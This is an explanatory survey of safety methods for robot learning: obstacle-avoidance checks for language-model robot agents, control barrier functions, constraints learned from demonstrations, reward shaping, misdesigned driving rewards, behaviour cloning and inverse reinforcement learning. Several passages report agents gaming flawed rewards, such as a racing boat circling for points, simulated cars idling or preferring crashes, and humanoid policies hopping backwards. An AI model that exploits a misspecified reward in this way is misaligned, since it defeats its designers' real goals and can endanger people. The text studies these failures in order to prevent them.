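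SafeHarness adds checks outside the language model. A vision model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the agent proposes a route as a series of points. The software rejects any route that brings the gripper or anything it holds within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the agent must plan again. If the obstacle is next to where the gripper will grasp or release an object, the gripper must approach from a direction that avoids it.

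| System | Obstacle undisturbed | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% | not reported |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 62.5% | 34.4% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with skills | 43.8% | 56.2% | 31.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra with skills | 34.4% | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with skills and SafeHarness | 86.9% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra with skills and SafeHarness | 91.9% | 81.2% | 78.1% |

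The rows with and without SafeHarness use the same model, skills and scenes, so they are good evidence that the checks caused the difference. Li and colleagues also credit the structure of the harness rather than the writing of code itself. The comparison with π0.5 and AEGIS is less controlled. Xu and colleagues report the same figures for these systems as Hu and colleagues, whose episodes ended after 300 or 550 steps, while SafeHarness had up to 900. The extra steps may have helped SafeHarness complete tasks, but they also gave it more chances to collide, so they cannot explain why it avoided collisions better.

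SafeHarness with GPT-5.5 left obstacles undisturbed in 82.5% of 40 trials on a real robot arm, compared with 45% for the plain GPT-5.5 agent and 17.5% for π0.5. Xu and colleagues call the route check a limited guarantee because it tests only for contact with the obstacle and relies on approximate measurements.

### A robot that stands still

The main objection to constraints, which also arose in the pen task, is that an agent can satisfy them by standing still. The row for GPT-6 Astra alone shows a version of this problem. The model left the obstacle undisturbed far more often without skills than with them, partly because many of its runs without skills failed before the arm got near the obstacle.

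The usual reply is that designers combine a constraint with a goal. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, put both into one calculation, which the 2019 overview writes as:

minimise ½uᵀHu + p·z² subject to V̇(x, u) ≤ −κ(V(x)) + z and ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The function V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, V̇ is its rate of change, and κ is an increasing function, with κ(0) = 0, that sets how fast V should fall. The matrix H weights control effort. The slack z lets the robot fall short on progress towards the goal, and p sets how heavily that shortfall is penalized. The safety condition has no slack, so when safety and progress conflict, the robot gives up progress. In adaptive cruise control, for example, the goal is the driver's chosen speed and the barrier is h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car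 ahead and τ is the minimum time gap. With a two-second gap at 30 m/s, the car must stay at least 60 m behind, even if this means driving below the chosen speed.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because the calculation guarantees that the arm stays safe but not that it reaches its goal. If a box is directly between the arm and its goal, the arm may stop in front of the box and stay there. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) is about such resting points. A filter changes one command at a time and cannot plan a route around the box, whereas SafeHarness requires a complete route that clears the obstacle and ends at the target.

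Avoidance can also disrupt a learned policy. On SafeLIBERO's longest tasks, AEGIS lowered π0.5's success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%, although it raised the average over all tasks. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle could lift the arm to heights that were rare in the VLA's training data, after which the VLA behaved erratically. Safer behaviour can take longer, too. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) tested another constraint method on the same benchmark. Over eight scenes, it avoided collisions in 84% of episodes on average, compared with 75% for AEGIS, but its episodes took about 50% more steps.

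### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

People often cannot write down every limit they follow, so researchers try to infer constraints from demonstrations. If a demonstrator takes a long route when a shorter one would earn more reward, a constraint probably rules out the shorter one. Some methods use a condition that holds at every step of an optimal run, λₜ · c(xₜ, uₜ) = 0, where c is zero at the limit and λₜ is the constraint's multiplier at step t. The multiplier can be positive only where the demonstrator is exactly at the limit. Elsewhere, the demonstration shows that a state is allowed but not how far away the limit is. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that learning a constraint accurately may therefore take many demonstrations, and proposes a method that actively seeks informative ones.

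Other methods, such as the one in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), alternate between two steps. They train a policy to maximise reward under the current guess at the constraint, then revise the guess to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. Running these policies on a real robot could be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by learning a model of the robot's motion from the safe demonstrations and using it to simulate small variations. If the demonstrator was acting optimally, any variation that would earn more reward must break the constraint somewhere, so the method can use it as an example of unsafe behaviour.

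On five simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues' method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method that also trained on possibly unsafe data. One four-legged robot still broke the constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 steps, down from 82 with the earlier method. In a simpler test with the same robot, the constraint was a minimum position on a track, and each method had to estimate that limit, which was −3.0. Their method estimated −2.05 and the earlier one −3.99. The errors are almost the same size, but the first only makes the robot too cautious, while the second lets it cross the real limit.

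The method assumes a known reward and a demonstrator who acts almost optimally. If the demonstrator takes a detour out of habit, the method may infer a barrier where there is none. The algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) instead balances caution against high-reward behaviour that may include unsafe steps, so it doesn't treat the inferred constraint as absolute.

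A shield or barrier can enforce a learned constraint at every step, but it then guarantees compliance only with the learned version, not with the limit the demonstrator followed. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated mazes, the learned and true forbidden regions overlapped in 71% of the area covered by either. Robots that planned with the learned regions spent 4% to 9% of their time steps in forbidden areas. Robots that planned with the true regions still spent 0% to 6% of their time steps there, because they sometimes cut corners when following a safe plan.

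## What happens when people write the reward by hand?

A constraint still needs a goal, and designers usually supply one by writing a reward function. The simplest kind gives one point when the agent finishes the task and nothing before that. Such a sparse reward stays close to what the designer wants, but an agent learns almost nothing from it until it succeeds by accident. If a task takes ten correct actions in a row and an untrained agent picks each one at random from six options, it succeeds about once in 60 million attempts. All the other attempts score zero, so the reward does not distinguish a policy that got nine actions right from one that got none right.

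With reward shaping, the agent trains on R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is the designer's addition. The agent gets a useful signal much earlier, but the addition can change which policy earns the most reward.

### A bonus for going in circles

Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give a small example. A bicycle moves along a row of four places, with the goal just past the last one. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for the step into the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so a bicycle that goes forward and back gains 1 point each time and can do so forever. Riding straight to the goal from the far end earns a one-time total of 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points.

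Whether looping is worth more than the direct route depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, endless looping is worth about 51 points and the direct route about 103, so the bonus does no harm. At γ = 0.999, looping is worth about 501 and the direct route about 106. Engineers often choose γ to make training easier, but here that choice alone determines whether the optimal behavior is to ride to the destination or loop forever.

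Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same fault in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They rewarded their agent for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The best-known case since then appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Unlike the bicycle's reward, which added a faulty bonus to the right goal, the boat's reward did not include finishing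 the race.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids the bicycle's problem. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can stand for how promising the state looks. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

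They prove that every policy that is best under R + F is also best under R, and the reverse. The reason becomes visible when one adds up the bonuses over a run of T steps, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to its first and last terms. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why neither term matters in an infinite run. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, and γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

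In the bicycle example, the four places get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also gets 9. Without discounting, a step forward earns 2 points as before, but a step back now loses 4. The loop loses 2 points, the same as without a bonus. The direct route earns 106 points instead of its original 97, and any other route from the same start to the goal also gains 9. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement by showing that single steps around a loop may still earn a positive bonus, though no policy can raise its total by looping.

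The pen task's reward of 0.1 points for each fence placed has the same flaw as the bicycle reward, because an agent can collect it repeatedly by placing a fence, breaking it and placing it again. If the reward instead came from a potential of 0.1 for each standing fence, the agent would lose the 0.1 when the fence came down. Runs that end need one more adjustment, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where and when they end. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes the term.

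The ideal potential is the total reward that the agent can still expect from each state if it acts optimally. Nobody knows this in advance, but a rough estimate is enough. On a grid where each move works 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a bonus makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. The designer's knowledge is therefore a first guess that experience can overwrite.

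According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), how much the guess helps depends on the learner's initial values and the task's other rewards, and adding one constant to every potential can speed up learning. Attempts to extend the guarantee have had mixed results. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for turning any bonus into a potential-based one and recounts how researchers found seven years later that it could change the best policy. They proposed fading the bonus out before training ends.

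Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of addition has this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful reinforcement learning on robots has used simpler, direct bonuses, which lack the guarantee. The theorem also guarantees only that the best policy under R stays the best. If someone added a potential to the boat's game score, circling in the lagoon would still earn more reward than finishing the race.

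### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, deal with the case where R itself is incomplete. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Jeon and colleagues later placed this idea beside demonstrations and comparisons in their general model of choices. For written rewards, the formula is

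P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(v, M))

Here v is the list of weights that the designer wrote, such as −0.2 for a step on grass, and w is the list the designer has in mind. M is the training world, and φ(v, M) is the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters when it optimises v in M. As before, β measures how reliably the designer chooses well. The designer is likely to write v if a robot that optimises v in M behaves well as judged by w.

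Suppose M contains dirt, grass and a target, and the robot later encounters lava. M has no lava, so the weight that w gives to lava drops out of the formula. A designer who hates lava would have been just as likely to write v as one who doesn't mind it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from v, even if v gives lava a weight of zero.

The robot then plans for the worst case. Suppose it loses 1 point per step and can take either a six-step path that crosses one square of lava or a ten-step path that avoids it. On the short path, it loses 6 points if lava is harmless and 106 if lava carries an extra 100-point penalty. On the long path, it loses 10 either way. If the robot gave the penalty a 1% chance and minimized its average loss, it would expect to lose 7 points on the short path and would cross the lava. Because it compares worst cases instead, it takes the long path to avoid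 the risk of losing 106 points.

In simulated grid worlds, robots that reasoned this way entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. This held even when the designer had forgotten lava and each square gave the robot only 50 raw sensor values. The method did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the reward used those labels. A classifier with no label for lava sometimes labels it a target, much as the pen agent's classifier gave sheep and cows the same label.

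A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that robots should ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead. Their method also has to solve a planning problem during inference, which limited it to small environments. It assumes that a weighted sum of known features can express the true reward.

A follow-up, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), describes software that searches before deployment for situations in which the current reward might go wrong, so that the designer can revise it. One of the most useful situations was a nearly empty road with two other cars. The simulated car crashed there, although a measure of difficulty would have rated the road as easy. The tests used a simulated designer that already had the right reward, so they are good evidence about which roads expose a fault but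 weaker evidence that people would repair it well.

### How experts write rewards

Designers mostly find faults in a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does, and then they adjust the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

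To study the consequences, Booth and colleagues used a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its real score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The team tried 5,196 such functions with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms.

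Some reward functions ranked near the top in one setup and near the bottom in another, and overall the rankings from different setups were largely unrelated. A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error is thus fitting it to one training setup, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in this world, and 68% overfitted their reward to their own algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53% wrote rewards whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted. The experts tended to grade each situation by how good it was, but the algorithm adds up the grades over time.

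A sensible-looking set of grades can go wrong in this way. Suppose the food and water are six steps apart, and the designer gives 1 point for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. An agent that stands at the water and drinks at every step earns at least 0.72 points a step. One that walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back earns at most 0.68, so the best policy under these grades is to stay at the water and never eat.

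### Rewards that favour a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards from 19 papers on learning to drive. At least 13 used shaping, such as rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, not changing lanes or steering straight ahead. These behaviours are usually good driving but sometimes bad. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving oddly. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of those papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

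One of their tests compares a car that drives well and crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Nine rewards came with enough detail for the calculation, and seven of them gave the crash the higher total. A stricter test asks how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

If a successful trip earns 1 point, a parked car 0 and a crash −10, driving and staying parked earn the same on average when 10/11 of trips succeed, or ten successes for every crash. On 10-kilometre routes, driving therefore earns more on average than staying parked as long as the car covers more than 105 km per collision. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 100,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

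By the team's rough estimate, none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still be acceptable under the strictest of them. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Designers use such small penalties because an untrained car crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is huge. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the car improves, but nobody in their sample reported doing this. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive automatic method for checking a driving reward.

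### One main term instead of many

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, compared a heavily shaped driving reward with a simple one as the amount of training increased. Their cars drive in CARLA, a city simulator, and receive exact information about the road and the other traffic. The test has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, with dangerous situations along the way. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

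The shaped reward comes from Roach, an earlier driving agent. At each step it adds up terms for how close the car's speed, position and heading are to those recommended by a set of hand-written driving rules. Jaeger and colleagues' own reward is

rₜ = RCₜ · Πpₜ − T

where RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t. The symbol Π means that all the penalty factors pₜ, each between 0 and 1, are multiplied together. T is a penalty that applies only when an infraction ends the run.

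| What the car does | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Collides or runs a red light | The run ends and T = 1 |
| Leaves the road, runs a stop sign, strays more than 30 m from the route or stands still for over 90 seconds | The run ends and T = 0 |
| Drives on the pavement or in oncoming lanes | p = 0 |
| Speeds | p falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Drives off-centre in its lane | p falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
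| Comes within a second of a predicted collision | p = 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Accelerates or turns uncomfortably | p between 0.5 and 1 for the next 500 steps |

A car that completes 0.2% of its route in one step would earn 0.2 points, but driving 4 km/h too fast and having had a recent near-collision each halve that, leaving 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 points. It can earn at most 100 points on a whole route because each stretch of road counts only once, whereas the bicycle's bonus had no such cap.

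Roach's reward led some cars, early in training, to wait at green lights for the next red. At a red light the recommended speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed term at every step. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green for a short time, and a car that drives on risks a collision. Many cars later stopped waiting at green lights, but they still slowed down as they approached one. One fully trained car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and sped up to 5 after it. The route-completion reward avoids this incentive because a stationary car earns nothing at any light.

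Jaeger and colleagues say that their reward specifies what to do, not how to do it. This is mostly true, but the lane-centre factor is a term that Knox and colleagues classify as shaping. Without it, the cars ignored lanes and used the whole width of the road.

### What happened at larger scale

The team trained both kinds of car with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. They varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps used for each policy update. Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. The driving scores below are averages over five training runs.

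| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the small mini-batch, the driving rules inside Roach's reward added 13 points. With the larger one, many of the cars hardly drove, because a car can earn the position and heading terms by standing still in the right place, facing the right way. Changing one training setting reversed the order of the two rewards, which is the overfitting Booth and colleagues described, here in a realistic task.

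The reason the mini-batch has this effect is less certain. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches average out the randomness that would otherwise help the policy escape a mediocre solution. Slow learning may also have contributed. If the total amount of data stayed the same, a mini-batch four times as large meant about a quarter as many updates. By the end of training, the cars had begun to accelerate but not yet to steer.

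The simple reward let the team scale training up to 300 million steps with mini-batches of 16,384, which took a week on one eight-GPU machine. The driving score reached 64, up from 31 in a comparable run of 10 million steps. Roach with its original settings scored 22, but it had far less data and a narrower view of the road, so the reward alone doesn't account for its lower score.

PDM-Lite, a planner made of hand-written rules, still scored higher than CaRL, with 73. It gets the type and parameters of the dangerous situation ahead, which no existing perception system supplies, and it has special rules for some of these situations. CaRL had to react to what it observed, and it drove 31% faster than PDM-Lite on average.

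The second simulator, nuPlan, replays 15-second scenes from real traffic. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car.

| Planner | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner, trained on human driving | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL, route completion | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, reward tuned to nuPlan's score | 93.9 | 93.1 |

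The team had to change the simple reward before it worked here. A car that finished its route before the 15 seconds were up could not gain or lose any more reward, and the cars drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. The team added a bonus for each step without a run-ending infraction, and these bonuses could total up to 60 of the 100 points.

The last row of the table complicates the case for simple rewards. In that version, Jaeger and colleagues summed separate terms for progress, distance from collisions, speed and comfort, weighted as in nuPlan's own score, and doubled the data to a billion steps. It beat the hand-written rules in both kinds of traffic. In early experiments in CARLA, the same reward made the cars drive worse, because a parked car scores well on comfort, safety and keeping to the speed limit. In nuPlan, each scene starts with the car already moving at the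 human driver's speed, so training doesn't get stuck on standing still.

Adding terms together can help when there is little data and mini-batches are small, because each shaped term encodes the designer's idea of how to drive and saves the agent a lot of searching. But the agent can get stuck when standing still, or waiting at a green light, already satisfies most of the terms. Whether it gets unstuck during training depends on the starting conditions and the algorithm. The evidence for the reversal comes from one shaped reward and one algorithm, and Jaeger and colleagues warn that the simple reward may be harder to learn from with methods based on Q-learning.

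### Better optimisation of the wrong reward

Roach's cars failed with large mini-batches because training got stuck, and they scored badly even on the reward they were trained on. More powerful training can also fail in the opposite way, by optimising a faulty reward too well. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour suddenly changes and its true reward drops sharply, so small-scale tests would give little warning of the drop.

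The simple driving reward shows this kind of fault under Knox and colleagues' test. A car that drives perfectly for half its route and then crashes collects about 49 points, and a parked car collects none, though a passenger would prefer the parked car. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that untrained cars would not learn to stay still. Their reward suits the benchmark because it closely follows the simulator's driving score, which also gives credit for half a route.

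*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found similar faults in HumanoidBench, a standard benchmark that gives simulated humanoid robots tasks with hand-written rewards. Of 67 policies trained on its walking and crawling tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two of the paper's authors judged all nine unnatural. To rule out the possibility that training caused the problem, the team also scripted two policies. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained ones.

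The team also tested a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch, trained on a reward that a language model wrote. The robot scored well on the benchmark's own hand-written reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

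## What do demonstrations teach, and what do they leave out?

A carer could guide the itch-scratching robot's arm at a comfortable pressure without knowing what that pressure is in newtons. If the recording includes force, it captures a skill the carer could not write down as a rule. Demonstrations can also convey taste. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that folds laundry, peels vegetables and makes espresso, and gives the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt as an example of something hard to express in language alone. A reward for folding would need terms for the edges, the creases and the collar, whereas a person who folds twenty shirts shows all of these at once. The model also folded T-shirts on a robot for which it had no laundry data, as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot.

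Physical skill can come from sources other than robot demonstrations. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without fine-tuning for the tasks, succeeded in 22.5% of attempts on 42 simulated tasks, compared with 19.3% for the best of five trained robot policies.

### Copying as supervised learning

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which treats every recorded moment as a worked example. The state s is the question and the demonstrator's action a is the answer. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to minimise

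L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where N is the number of recorded pairs and π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. A pair adds 0.11 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. An image classifier learns in the same way, with labels in place of actions. Cloning needs no reward and no trial and error.

For continuous actions such as steering angles, a simpler loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. This loss works poorly when demonstrators differ. If half the demonstrators steer left around a tree and half steer right, steering straight ahead gives the smallest average error. Many current robot models therefore use output methods that can represent several distinct actions, such as diffusion and flow matching, which turn random noise into an action over several steps.

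The loss also gives every pair equal weight. A recording of the pen task has about 2,400 pairs, and perhaps one of them places the gate. A policy that copies everything else and misses that click is wrong on 0.04% of the pairs, but it builds a pen without a gate.

### Why small errors grow

Training measures a policy's errors in the states the demonstrator visited, but a running policy has to act in the states its own actions lead to. If a cloned driving policy drifts half a metre off centre, it may be in a position that no recording covers, and its next error is then likely to be larger.

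Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, a run lasts T steps, and the policy π departs from the expert's policy π* with probability ε per step, averaged over the states the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the expert could also have reached, so the chance that it makes a mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε. After that mistake it may not recover, and at worst it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

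With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 100. That is the most a 100-step run can incur, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the policy copies the expert correctly 99% of the time. The policy may still do much better. Suppose it has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step, never recovers, and incurs a cost of 1 for the mistake and for every step after it. It then finishes 37% of its runs without a mistake, and its average extra cost is about 37. Doubling the run to 200 steps triples that average to about 114.

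### Correcting the learner where it goes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first clones the expert. It then runs its own policy, the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action, and training starts again on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the data include the learner's typical mistakes and the way back from them. The bound becomes

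J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate on the states that the learners themselves visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 2, the main term is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2 instead of 100.

This result depends on the car being able to recover from a mistake. If one wrong action sends it off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100. The learner must also be able to represent a policy that matches the expert on all the collected states. The proof also assumes a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally lack.

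Later theory suggests that the penalty for longer tasks can be smaller or larger than earlier work indicated, depending on the type of action. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a different loss can remove the penalty when actions are discrete. In continuous control, which includes most robots, errors can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone does not prevent this. One remedy is action chunking, in which the policy outputs a short sequence of actions and carries it out before choosing again. With chunks of ten, a run of 100 steps has ten decisions instead of 100, but the robot reacts more slowly to surprises.

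Compounding may matter less in practice than these bounds imply. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) compared policies trained on 100 to 1,000 scripted demonstrations and found that compounding errors had a large effect on the best chunk length only with 100 demonstrations. That length depended more on whether the expert's next action was based on the past as well as the present. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning got worse as tasks grew longer, and DAgger less so, but it suggests that the deeper cause is a learner that cannot represent what the expert does, not a shortage of data. The pen agent has this limitation because its classifier gives sheep and cows the same label.

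### The brake light on the dashboard

A learner may copy every recorded action and still learn the wrong reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a cloned policy can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in the road. Hiding the dashboard would make the policy drive better, even though it would have less information.

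A policy's own recent actions can mislead it in the same way. If a driver changes actions once every 50 steps, a policy that always repeats the previous action matches the recording 98% of the time. But if it starts from a standstill, it never moves. Testing it on more recordings would not expose the fault, because drivers usually repeat their previous action in those too.

De Haan and colleagues narrow down the possible causes by running candidate policies or asking the expert about selected states. DAgger can also help, because the learner's own driving produces cases that the recordings lack, such as a pedestrian ahead while the light is off. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most VLAs use only the current observation. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and policies trained on them can learn to rely on cues that don't cause the correct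 action. But a model without history has no record of which drawer it has already searched.

A related problem is that cloning cannot separate a demonstrator's habits from the task, so a player who jumps while walking for no reason produces a policy that jumps. Cloning also has nothing to copy for states the demonstrator never entered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that imitation reproduces only behaviour found in its data and does not enforce safety. If someone always carries a mug well clear of a laptop, the recordings contain no example of moving a mug away from one, so what the robot does beside a laptop depends on how its network extrapolates.

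### Many rewards behind one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reason for the demonstrator's behaviour. It searches for a reward function R under which the demonstrated policy earns at least as much reward as any other policy, then trains an agent on R. This gives the agent a goal even in states the demonstrator never visited.

But many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes, since every policy then earns the same. If R passes, so do 2R and R plus any of Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based bonuses. These changes are harmless, but other differences between passing rewards are not. Suppose that sheep are the nearest animals in every village where people recorded the pen task. A point for each sheep in the pen and a point for each animal from the nearest herd explain the recordings equally well, but in a village where cows are nearest, the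 first reward favors putting sheep in the pen and the second favors cows.

Jeon and colleagues' model of choices removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose a demonstrator could have taken four routes and takes the same one three times. Under the zero reward, the chance of this is (1/4)³, or 1.6%. Under a reward that puts that route 2 points above the others, with β = 1, the chance is 36%, so the demonstrations make the zero reward 23 times less likely relative to the other. But no number of demonstrations can separate two rewards that agree on the score of every option the demonstrator had. Telling those rewards apart requires a new situation or a question to the person.

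### How current robot models learn

A VLA usually starts as a network already trained on images and text from the web. Developers then train it on demonstrations from many robots and tasks, sometimes tens of thousands of hours of them. The objective is essentially the cloning loss, except that the model takes camera images and an instruction as input and predicts a chunk of future actions instead of a single one. Next, developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the target task, which Kadam and Parsa call the default way to adapt a model.

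A further stage lets the robot practise. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, had robots attempt laundry folding, box assembly and espresso making, while an expert sometimes took over to correct mistakes. Each step costs 1 point and a failed attempt costs a large extra penalty. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward still to come. The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than predicted:

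A = (reward over the next n steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

For example, if the network expects 60 more steps to success and, ten steps later, expects 40, the advantage is 60 − 40 − 10 = 10. During training, each action gets a positive label if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task, and a negative label otherwise. At run time, the robot always gets the positive label as part of its input, so it can learn from clumsy attempts without reproducing them.

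On some of the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would have achieved this. Taking over from the robot disrupts the task, even experts do it unevenly, and a correction does little to make the robot faster. The reward covers only success and speed, so the way the robot does the task still comes mostly from the people who demonstrated it.

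Ai and colleagues also train on failures and weak demonstrations, but they have people judge quality directly by scoring recordings from 1 to 5 and marking the segments that contain mistakes. The model receives these labels during training, and at run time the operator can ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

### What a correction means

When a person takes over from a robot, the action they choose may be exactly the right one, or merely better than what the robot was about to do. HG-DAgger, a widely used variant of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, treats it as the right one and clones it. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat it as a comparison. Their system records both the human's action a_p and the robot's rejected proposal a_w, and it adds a term to the training loss:

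g(s) · (‖a − a_p‖ − ‖a − a_w‖)

Here a is the action that the current policy would take. Minimising the term moves the policy towards the human's action and away from the rejected one. The gate g(s), between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this effect. It is large where the human's action still has a higher estimated value than the policy's, and it shrinks as that difference narrows. Training also pushes the gate towards zero in states where nobody intervened. The robot continues to learn from a task reward of 1 for success, which an image classifier assigns.

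The team trained a real robot arm to press a bell from above, push a ball and move a sandbag. During training, an operator took over at times with a 3D mouse. The team then tested each policy without the operator.

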